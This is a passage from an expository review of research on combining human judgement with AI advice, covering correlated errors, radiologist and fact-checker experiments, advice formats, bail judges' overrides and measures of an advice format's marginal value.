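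The most frequent disagreement is not always best, though. If both advisers are nearly uninformative and disagree almost all the time in both states, their disagreement provides almost no information about the state. One relation between two yes-or-no advisers is the least useful in every decision, but there may be no single best relation, because which one is most useful can depend on the decision.

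Cheng and Börgers acknowledge that some of these relations may be impossible to arrange. For example, a hospital can't order an AI that errs only where its clinicians don't. The nearest practical step is probably to train the AI to predict what clinicians miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend. They aim to reduce overlap, but if a system is trained mainly on clinicians' mistakes, its errors might become negatively correlated with theirs rather than independent. To benefit, clinicians would have to treat disagreement as normal and agreement as strong evidence, and a clinician who neglects the correlation would underestimate the strength of that evidence.

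### When nobody knows the correlation

Often nobody has measured how the clinician's errors relate to the AI's. For such cases, *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* identifies the rule that gives the highest payoff under the least favourable correlation. With two states and two actions, that rule is to follow whichever source is better on its own for the decision in question and ignore the other.

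The paper illustrates this with a treatment that is worth 30 for a patient with Covid and −20 for a patient with flu. The two diseases are equally likely. A cough appears in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. No study has looked at both symptoms together. Treating everyone with a cough yields 8.5 per patient on average, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5.

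If the hospital uses the cough alone and ignores the fever, the yield is always 8.5. Treating patients who have a cough or no fever yields slightly more, 8.75, if the symptoms are unrelated among patients with the same disease. But under the least favourable correlation, every Covid patient without a fever also has a cough, while no flu patient without a fever does. Compared with using the cough alone, the rule then adds only flu patients, and the yield falls to 7.5. Requiring both a cough and no fever is riskier still, with a guaranteed yield of 5. In this case, using the cough alone yields at most 0.25 less than the best rule for unrelated symptoms.

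With more options, it can be right to use both sources, each for the comparison it is better at. Suppose there is also a treatment for flu, with the payoffs reversed, and a patient can receive both treatments. Using either symptom alone for both decisions guarantees a total payoff of 15. Using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees 17. By analogy, an AI that rarely misses a disease might decide who can safely go home, while a clinician who seldom raises a false alarm decides who needs surgery. With three or more states, even a choice between two actions may call for more than one source.

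Knowing why the sources are correlated doesn't necessarily narrow down how they are correlated. The paper shows that every kind of correlation remains possible even when the only link between the clinician and the AI is a common origin, such as the same film. That origin could contain any pair of messages, with the clinician passing on one and the AI the other. The cue model gives a definite answer about shared evidence only because it also assumes that both sides average cues whose errors are unrelated.

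This cautious approach can miss good decisions when signals are complements. In the example of the disease that affects one person in a thousand, neither the clinician's flag nor the AI's justifies an operation alone, but two unrelated flags do. A hospital that guards against the worst correlation would never operate, because the second flag might only repeat the first. The paper proves that, with two states, some rule with the best guarantee always stays within the range of what the individual sources recommend. When both recommend the same action, the rule selects it. A decision-maker who knows that the errors are unrelated can do better by going beyond what either source alone would recommend.

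Format also matters less to someone this cautious. The guarantee is the same whether each source shows its evidence or reports only a probability, and with two states a bare recommendation is just as good. With three or more states, a recommendation can be worse than the evidence. In the two-coin example, seeing the AI's coin gives the human the right answer every time. But neither the coin nor the AI's uninformative report of 50% adds anything to the guarantee, because the guarantee must hold even if the coins have nothing to do with the state.

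## Experiments with people who have their own evidence

A trial that records only whether AI advice improved accuracy can't show whether a disappointing result occurred because the advice added little to what people already knew or because they used it poorly. To tell the two apart, researchers also need to know what people would have decided without the advice, what the AI reported in the same cases, and what the right answers were. They can then estimate how accurate an ideal reader would have been using both the unaided decisions and the AI's reports, and compare that with how accurate people were with the advice.

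### Radiologists with and without a clinical history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. In some cases the radiologists also saw an AI system's probability for each of several conditions, in some the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and in some both. The AI had only the X-ray, as the radiologists knew, so the history was their private information.

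The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The radiologists gave a probability for each and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so a panel of five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. A condition counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. The main outcome was the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the reference answer of 0 or 1.

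When the radiologists saw only the X-ray, the gap averaged 0.226. Showing them the AI's probabilities as well moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not narrow the gap, which grew by 0.003 (standard error 0.004). Adding the patient's history to the X-ray instead narrowed the gap by 0.009, or 4%.

The AI's advice could have helped the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for someone who ranks every patient with the condition above every patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A simple statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided one scored 0.88. For most radiologists, then, the AI's probability and their own each contained information the other lacked. This suggests that the radiologists did not improve because they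 used the advice poorly.

The evidence that the history helped is weaker than it looks, because the panel had read the history too. Radiologists who read it may have agreed with the panel more often without being right more often. The results also varied when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis in other ways. In the table, a negative number means a smaller gap, and every standard error is 0.003 or 0.004.

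| Reference answer | Effect of the AI's probabilities | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's yes or no (main analysis) | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Panel's average probability | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Panel's yes or no, clear cases only | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Panel's yes or no, after recalibrating the radiologists' probabilities | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Other participants who saw the history | +0.008 | −0.014 |
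| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The patient's history helps most when the people who set the reference answers had also seen it, and not at all when they had seen only the X-ray. The AI's apparent skill also depends on the reference answers. When these came from other participants who had the history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists.

The design can also be used to test whether the AI's advice and the history were complements or substitutes in practice, but the result was inconclusive. The AI's effect on the gap differed by only 0.001 between cases with and without the history, and the margin of error was about 0.01, as large as the whole effect of the history.

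### How the radiologists combined the two sources

The average effect is flat because gains and losses cancel out. The gap narrowed when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was below 20%, and widened when it was middling. The AI improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal reader would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

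For 68 of the radiologists, the researchers had the same person's probability for the same patient both with and without the AI. They used these pairs to fit the equation

log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

where the strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal reader has b and d equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' d was 0.88, but their b was only 0.26. AI evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 10 therefore multiplied theirs by about 1.8.

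The radiologists also seem to have ignored the fact that the AI's estimate was based on the same film. Agarwal and colleagues compared several versions of the equation, and the best fit by far was the one in which radiologists treat the AI's estimate as if it came from an unrelated source. That mistake can lead someone to revise in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients, the radiologist's estimate of its probability is 60%, and the AI's is 30%. A radiologist who ignores the shared film becomes more suspicious, because 30% is above average. But when a film looks that suspicious to a radiologist, the AI's estimate is usually higher than 30%, so an ideal reader might become less suspicious. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their probabilities on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them.

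The researchers then sorted the radiologists' unaided assessments by what someone who ignored the shared film would do on seeing the AI's figure.

| Revision by someone who ignores the shared film | Share of assessments | Radiologists' change in gap | Ideal reader's change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
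| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by group size, these changes average about zero for the radiologists and −0.077 for the ideal reader, which is roughly a third of the original gap. Some of the ideal reader's advantage may come from correcting the radiologists' miscalibrated probabilities, because the researchers estimated the ideal probabilities with a model trained on the reference answers. This problem affects the AUC comparison less, since AUC depends only on how someone ranks patients.

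Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that fear of liability made them willing to raise a probability but not to lower one. The analysis can't show what the radiologists were thinking, and they may have misunderstood how the AI worked. The researchers did not preregister this comparison of models.

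Forty-eight percent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits. They cite Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) for the finding that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more.

### Correlation neglect without an AI

People also double-count shared evidence in much simpler tasks without AI. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy estimate of it. One group of 47 participants received the four estimates separately. Another 47 received A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with one of the others.

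Suppose A's estimate is 100 and the other three are all 60. The best guess is their average, 70. The second group sees 100, 80, 80 and 80, which average 85 because A's estimate has a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. Anyone in that group could recover the original estimates by doubling each report and subtracting 100. The two formats therefore contain the same information, and an ideal reader would do equally well with either. Any difference between the groups must come from how people use the reports.

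On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the answer from simply averaging the four figures, the median participant scored 0.68 with the overlapping reports and 0.05 with the separate estimates. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments for other participants, the medians hardly changed, at 0.65 and 0.02. Over ten rounds, participants with overlapping reports did not get better at correcting for the overlap.

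These medians combine people who behaved very differently. Of the 94 participants who saw overlapping reports at either level of pay, an estimated 14% corrected for the overlap almost completely, 69% made little correction, and the rest were erratic. In a simpler version of the task, the median participant made no error, so many people can allow for shared evidence when the structure is easy to see. A radiologist given an AI's probability has only one report to correct for, but she has no exact rule for how it relates to her own reading, so her task could be easier or harder than the laboratory one.

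### Newer studies of radiologists and fact-checkers

The AI in the radiology experiment dates from 2019, so the results describe how people used an early system. Radiologists have since used commercial tools long enough to change their habits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Over the whole study, a few radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

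Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists learned to give the AI the weight it deserved, which would reduce the underuse that Agarwal and colleagues found. They may also have fallen because the radiologists stopped acting on things that only they knew, such as the patient's history. The figures measure how often radiologists agreed with the AI, not whether the findings they rejected were wrong. Patient mortality did not change as the tool spread, but mortality is too indirect a measure to show why rejections fell.

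In a later version of the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky find that people give the AI too little weight mainly because they are overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they distrust the AI. If the same is true of clinicians, telling them how often they are wrong themselves might help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

The two experiments also lead to different conclusions about when to show people the AI's probability. In both, the best policy lets the AI decide alone in many cases where it is confident and gives most uncertain cases to people. Fact-checkers should see the AI's probability in those uncertain cases, although showing it improved accuracy by a negligible amount. Radiologists should usually not see it, because a middling probability tends to mislead them.

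### The same weight in every case

People can also go wrong by averaging their own prediction with an algorithm's in the same proportions in every case, even though they have useful private information in only some cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, calls this *naïve advice weighting*.

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. It is right about the ordinary product, but it doesn't account for a promotion that will raise sales of the other to 140. A manager who knows about the promotion, but tends to guess 20 units too high, predicts 120 and 160. Averaging the two predictions equally gives 110 and 130, so both are off by 10. The manager should have ignored her own guess for the ordinary product and added 40 to the algorithm's prediction for the promoted one. No fixed weight on her own guess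 gets both products right. A weight of two-thirds, for example, gives the correct 140 for the promoted product but 113 for the ordinary one.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their own prediction error by between 20% and 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something valuable and not closely enough when they didn't.

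In a second experiment, the researchers tested *feature transparency*, telling people which features the algorithm uses but not how it combines them. Prediction error fell by 25%. An ideal reader learns nothing new from such a list, or from a statement of a model's overall accuracy, so the improvement must have come from participants using the predictions and their private information better. With the list, they could better judge when to depart from the algorithm and by how much.

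A third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. Error fell by 34%. In the sales example, participants would start from 100 and ask what the promotion adds, without first making a separate prediction. A clinician could similarly start from the AI's probability and consider only the findings from the physical examination.

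This approach requires people to separate what they know from what the algorithm already takes into account. That is easy with a promotion that isn't among the algorithm's inputs. It is harder with an X-ray, where the human and the AI may use different parts of the same image. The radiologists knew that their AI used only the X-ray and passed a comprehension test before starting, but they still treated its probability as unrelated to their own reading. Knowing which inputs an AI receives may therefore help little when the human has the same inputs.

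### Simpler labels and fuller explanations

A format that contains less information can lead to better decisions if people use it more effectively. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject simplified versions of real loan applications. A correct decision earned a $0.10 bonus. Some participants saw only the application. Others also saw either an AI's probability or whether the AI's score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group.

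The participants knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Their own judgements did not help to predict repayment once the researchers took the AI's score into account. Wrongly approving a loan cost the same as wrongly rejecting one, so an ideal reader would approve whenever the probability of repayment was above 50%. The 50% label showed whether it was, so they would do equally well with the label or the probability.

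The actual participants were 4 percentage points more accurate with the label than with the probability, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 4 points closed 40% of the gap to an ideal reader. By these figures, ideal use of the AI would have raised accuracy by about 12 points over no AI, but the probability raised it by only 2. The study can therefore separate the two explanations of a disappointing result, because it shows that the probability was valuable but people used it badly. The 30% and 70% labels also did worse than the 50% label, so simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

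The result may not hold for people with private information. A loan officer who has learned that an applicant is about to lose a job needs to know whether the AI's figure was 55% or 95%, and the label doesn't show this. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that as AI systems take in more kinds of data, people will have less and less information that AI lacks. The simpler format is a good choice where that is true, but elsewhere a designer has to weigh people's better use of the label against the information it leaves out.

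Adding an explanation has more mixed effects. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 15 diagnoses each and paid them for accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong, so the students followed explained advice more often whether or not it was right. If those effects don't depend on how often the AI errs, explanations raise average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, and they would add about 2.5 points if it was right 80% of the time.

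An explanation is valuable to someone with private information if it helps them decide when to overrule the AI. Despite the average gain, these explanations made the students less likely to overrule it when they should have. A more accurate AI would make this harm rarer, but the students would still be no better at recognising its mistakes. The feature lists in the sales experiment, by contrast, helped people decide when to depart from the algorithm.

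The most direct test of the theory would compare several advice formats among people with different amounts of private information, and none of these experiments does that. The radiology experiment comes closest because it varied both the history and the AI's advice, but it gave that advice only as a probability.

### Judges who override a risk score

If a judge knows something useful that a risk score leaves out, the judge's overrides should lead to better decisions than following the score. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed quasi-experimental methods for this problem in bail decisions. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data come from one US city and begin in October 2016.

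Such methods typically use differences in how often judges release similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with the same risk score, a strict judge releases 70 in 100, and 14 of them miss court or commit an offence. A lenient judge releases 90 in 100, and 22 of them do. If the lenient judge releases everyone whom the strict judge would release, then 8 of the 20 extra defendants miss court or offend. This 40% is an estimate of the failure rate for people whom the strict judge detained. With enough judges, researchers can use such estimates to compare a judge's overrides with what would have happened under the algorithm.

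Angelova and colleagues find that 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and most judges' overrides are no better than random choices. The remaining 10% outperform the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

For most judges, overrides do not add useful information overall, but they may still have useful private information. A judge might correctly read a defendant's expression of remorse in one case and overreact to a shocking detail in the next, and the two could cancel out. The study measures what judges do with everything they know, so it can't separate a lack of private information from poor use of it. The successful 10% of judges show that human judgement can improve on the score, although some of them may have done so by making better use of the shared file than the algorithm did, not by using evidence it lacked.

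The format of advice can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) stresses that the judges' decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions did not.

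Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a decision-maker expects from a choice. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the person reoffends. In an experiment that compares formats, a label may therefore seem more useful than a probability when it has only made one choice easier to defend. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) account for such responses when designing advice. Their framework compares what someone does after a recommendation with what that person would do if the algorithm sent none. McLaughlin and Spiess use it to explain why some recommendation algorithms worked better than others in a simulated hiring task.

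Judges' behavior around elections is further evidence that they follow advice for reasons other than the information it contains. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. How often defendants missed court or reoffended before trial changed little.

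## Measuring what a format adds and choosing one

A hospital can estimate what an advice format would add to its clinicians' own evidence before showing the format to anyone. It needs a record, like the one from the radiology experiment, of clinicians' unaided decisions, the format's output and the right answers for the same patients. The format's estimated marginal value is the best average payoff anyone could get by using the decisions and the advice together, minus the best they could get by using the decisions alone.

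In the original scan example, such a record would show that clinicians' readings are reliable on unflagged scans and no better than chance on flagged ones. An analyst could calculate the flag's marginal value of 0.10 from the counts without knowing what an artefact is.

Small differences between formats take more data to detect. The flag outperforms the label that shares the clinician's errors by only 0.02 per patient. If the label's corrections are all on scans with artefacts, the hospital would need records for about 850 patients before that difference was twice its standard error.

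### Why separate accuracy figures are not enough

Even precise accuracy figures for the clinician and the AI separately can't replace a joint record. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each, and the clinician and the AI each put a patient's probability of disease at either 80% or 40%.

| AI's figure | Clinician's figure | Patients | Sick at Hospital 1 | Sick at Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
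| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

At both hospitals the clinician and the AI are perfectly calibrated, each is right for 70 patients, and they disagree about 20. If the clinician averages the two figures and diagnoses disease when the average is above 50%, the diagnosis is right for 80 patients at Hospital 2 but only 60 at Hospital 1, fewer than either gets right alone. To reach 80 at Hospital 1, the clinician would have to rule out disease whenever the two disagree. If they always gave the same figure, each could still be right for 70 patients, but the AI would add no information.

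Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem affects every way of combining calibrated probabilities, including averaging, majority votes and following the more confident party. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party in any setting. Any reliable rule that turns the probabilities into a yes-or-no answer in a fixed way must always follow the same party. So a rule that produces a team gain in some settings must do worse than everyone involved in others.

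Under the theorem, a rule may switch to another party only if that party is completely certain. An AI's report of 95% is not enough, because the figure is correct on average over all the cases in which the AI reports it but may be far too high in those where the clinician disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest a cautious division of labour in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

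The theorem applies to someone who knows nothing about how the parties' errors relate. Independent errors would remove the obstacle, but a hospital can't ensure independence when the clinician and the AI read the same film. The other remedy is to learn how the errors relate from the joint record of both parties' predictions and the outcomes. A follow-up, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026), uses "reliance patterns", researchers' term for how people take up AI advice, to derive conditions for a team gain.

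### Agent-complementary information value

Guo and colleagues turn the procedure into a general measure. If D is the recorded decision and F is the format, the agent-complementary information value of F is

V(F,D) − V(D).

This is the marginal value with the recorded decision D used in place of the private information H. To estimate it, an analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from D and another to predict it from D and F. For each case, the analyst finds the best action according to each model and scores both actions against what happened, then averages the difference across cases. The analyst should use cases that the models did not see in training, because a model that has memorised its data makes any format look useful. D and F can be images or written reports as long as a model can learn from them.

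The estimate depends on how good the models are. When Guo and colleagues applied three standard methods to the same chest X-ray data, the estimated standalone value of the images ranged from 0.076 to 0.108 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. They prove that correcting the models' calibration could raise the estimate by at most twice the average calibration error of the model that uses both signals. In their data that limit was between 0.05 and 0.08, so the estimate could still be much too low. Errors in the model that uses only D instead make the format look more valuable than it is.

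Guo and colleagues compared five AI models that predicted heart problems from X-rays. They repeated the calculation across threshold probabilities, in steps of 0.01, so that they could rank the models without choosing a payoff. One model added the most to radiologists' reports at every threshold, and another added the least. All five supplied at least 20% of the total available value that the reports did not.

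That share may be too high. A simple program had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of what the AI seemed to add may have been in the full text. The ranking of the models could also reverse with private information other than these reports, unless the reveal-or-refine condition holds.

Testing signals one at a time can miss complements. In the kidney example where half of the scans are mirror images, the scan and the mirror flag would each have zero value alone. Guo and colleagues therefore use the *Shapley value*, which averages what a signal adds over every possible order of adding the signals. The flag adds nothing if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, as is the scan's.

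With many signals, there are too many orders to check. The authors offer a shortcut that adds the most valuable remaining signal at each step, but it is dependable only when signals are substitutes. In the kidney example, it would give all the credit to whichever signal it added second. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* that no method of this kind can credit a signal whose complement is missing from the data.

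### Finding and highlighting what people miss

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, first unaided and then with an AI's prediction. The available information consisted of seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face, plus the judgements of the people and the AI. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total value of that information, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements carried only about 30%.

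An ideal reader who saw the AI's prediction would have kept all of its value. The analysis may somewhat understate what individuals knew, because it pools answers from people who may have used the percentage scale differently. If one person says 70% where another would say 50%, the pooled figures are less informative than either person's own. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The measure can also identify what people overlook. In the 2024 analysis of the same data, the flickering face would have added the most of any feature to people's unaided judgements and the least to the AI's predictions, which suggests the AI had used it and people had not. Seeing the AI's prediction helped only slightly, and people could still have made much better use of the flicker.

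Such results could guide how AI predictions are explained. SHAP, a common explanation method, splits a prediction into contributions from each of the model's inputs. It might show, for example, that a house's age lowered its estimated price by $7,500. Guo and colleagues created a variant that measures how much each input contributes to the payoff the prediction could add beyond the human's own judgement. An input scores highly if it gives the prediction information that people's judgements lack.

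In one experiment, 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses with an AI's help. Everyone saw six features of each house, but two had meaningless names and rescaled values, so people could make little use of them. One of the AI models used all six. Its prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points, and adding a SHAP explanation did not increase the reduction (5.88 points). When the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's guesses, the reduction was 6.94 points.

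The highlights contained nothing new for an ideal reader, so they must have helped people use what was already on the screen. The reported p-values of 0.002 and 0.010 make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the tests treat each person's 12 guesses as independent. The researchers also disguised the two features, so the AI's advantage was easier to point out than it would be on a real X-ray.

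### What the records leave out

A recorded decision may reveal little of what the clinician knew. Suppose the further test in the scan example is worth 0.80 instead of 0.75. A clinician with only a reading then tests everyone, so the record contains the same decision for every patient. An analyst using that record would value the artefact flag at zero and the label that shares the clinician's errors at 0.05. But for a clinician who has the reading, the flag is worth 0.09 and the label 0.05, so the hospital would choose the wrong format. It could avoid this by asking clinicians to record their reading and confidence as well as their decision.

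Advice can also look more useful than it is when records omit much of what the decision-maker knew. If a clinician noticed a shadow but the decision does not reflect it, an AI that reports the shadow will seem to add new information.

Missing outcomes cause a different problem. If a hospital learns the true diagnosis only for patients who have a biopsy, it has no outcomes for those whom clinicians wrongly sent home, the patients the AI's advice might have helped most. Following up all patients for a few months would fill part of the gap. Decisions can also change outcomes. In the record, a patient who stays well because of prompt treatment may look like one who never needed it.

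### Testing whether people know something the AI does not

The same kind of record can show whether human judgement adds anything to the AI. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that pairs patients with identical or nearly identical recorded characteristics, then randomly swaps the human decisions within each pair. If people know nothing beyond those characteristics, the swaps should improve the decisions about as often as they worsen them.

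One test used data from 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient, a choice that a standard risk score based on nine characteristics can also guide. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55% overall. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%. That rule would have missed 2% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with 1% for the doctors.

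The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. This result would be extremely unlikely if the doctors had no other useful information. They may have asked about blood thinners, which increase the risk of severe bleeding but are not part of the score. Based on accuracy alone, the score would have looked like a good replacement for the doctors, though the two might do better together.

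This hospital system also avoided much of the missing-outcome problem. A specialist decided later whether admitted patients needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients returned.

The test shows that people have extra information but not that the information is worth using, because it compares doctors' decisions with shuffled versions of them rather than with the best decisions based on the score. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) show how large the difference between having extra information and having information worth using can be. They paired an AI model with each of five radiologists on each of five chest conditions, for 25 combinations in all, and used the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. On average, the radiologist's opinion greatly improved the AI's probabilities.

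Whether the improvement mattered for decisions depended on the payoffs. With a treatment threshold of 50%, every combination had some estimated decision value, which tended to be higher in cases where the radiologist improved the prediction more. With a threshold of 83%, 18 of the 25 combinations had none, because the radiologist's opinion never changed the best action. Even among the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most, an average of 97% had no estimated decision value from the radiologist's opinion. A hospital that sent cases for human review whenever people had extra information would waste much of its reviewers' time.

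Estimates of decision value can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues ran simulations in which human knowledge could never change the best action, and deliberately distorted the estimated probabilities. Shifting the log-odds by 1, which would turn 50% into 73%, could make the knowledge appear valuable in 23% to 40% of cases.

### Choosing a format from an accuracy curve

Marginal value is an upper limit, so a hospital also needs to predict what people will do with each format. Testing every possible format would take too long. In their work on fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring a single curve instead. The curve, c(x), is the share of cases that people classify correctly when the AI tells them that the probability of "true" is x. If c depends only on x, a designer can use it to predict people's accuracy with untested formats.

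In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while shown the AI's exact probability. Their estimated accuracy was lowest when that probability was in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. They were right about 73% of the time when the AI's probability was 24%, 64% when it was 57%, and 79% when it was 81%.

Suppose the AI reports 24% for 42 statements and 81% for another 58. People who see these exact figures should classify about 76% of the statements correctly. If the display instead gave both groups the same message, that message would stand for their average, 57%, and the curve predicts that people would classify only 64% correctly. When a curve bends upwards like this, an exact figure is at least as good as any format that merges figures.

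The curve also shows when the AI should decide alone. If it does, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When x was below 33% or above 69%, that probability was higher than the accuracy of people who were shown the AI's figure, so the best policy leaves those cases to the AI.

The researchers then tested five designs on new participants.

| What people see | Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
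|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| One of three figures: 24%, 57% or 81% | People | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Exact AI figure | People | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Only the average for the cases they receive | AI when confident, otherwise people | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Exact AI figure | AI when confident, otherwise people | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The prediction for exact figures with people deciding is the accuracy from the first stage. The most useful finding for a designer is that three possible figures worked as well as the exact one. A statistical rule that made the best use of both the AI's figures and people's reported probabilities reached 75.3%, so a more elaborate exchange between the AI and people could have improved accuracy only slightly.

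Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to predict the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design would still send some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The forecast assumes that people would do as well at a given figure as before, which may not hold if the statements a stronger model is still uncertain about are also harder for people.

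### Where the curve fails

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. This rules out effects of wording, such as a recommendation that makes a choice easier to defend. The assumption also typically fails when the human's evidence and the AI's are dependent given the truth. Amin and colleagues point out that their own model addresses this case.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the failure with a person whose evidence always matches the AI's. If the AI displays 50% because its evidence is uninformative, the person's evidence is uninformative too, and the person is right half the time. Now suppose the AI's evidence reveals the answer in every case, but the AI still displays 50% for all of them. The person also knows the answer and is always right, even though the displayed probability is the same as before.

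In the fact-checking experiment, the dependence was weak, with correlations of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. This dependence probably explains why people without AI figures did better than predicted, since the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people. The dependence could be much stronger for a radiologist and an AI that read the same film.

The method can't work for some formats. A curve based only on the probability of disease would predict that the artefact flag in the scan example makes no difference, because the flag leaves that probability unchanged. A designer who wants to compare a reliability warning with a probability has to test the warning on people or estimate its marginal value from joint records.

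### When the person's aims differ

So far the designer and the person receiving the advice have wanted the same thing. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies an organisation that designs an algorithm and, after seeing its prediction, either acts on it or passes the case to an employee. The employee has private information but may need more or less evidence than the organisation before acting. One motivating case is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the highest risk scores trigger an automatic response and a social worker decides on the remaining reports.

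In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 300 reports of maltreatment, of which 120 are well founded. Investigating a well-founded report earns 7 points, investigating an unfounded one loses 3, and doing nothing scores 0. The agency therefore wants an investigation whenever the probability that a report is well founded is above 30%. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and starts one only when that probability is above 60%. The worker's own impression of a family is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the algorithm's.

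| Algorithm | Ratings | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% for every report | 564 |
| Most informative available | 80% for 100 reports, 20% for 200 | 500 |
| Less informative | 80% for 60 reports, 30% for 240 | 602 |

Without an algorithm, a worrying impression raises the probability from 40% to 73%, and the worker investigates. A reassuring impression lowers it to 14%, and the worker does not. The agency would make the same choices. With the most informative algorithm, the agency itself investigates all 100 reports rated 80% and earns 500 points. But for a report rated 20%, a worrying impression raises the probability only to 50%. The agency would want an investigation at that level, but the worker doesn't start one, so the worker's information is not used.

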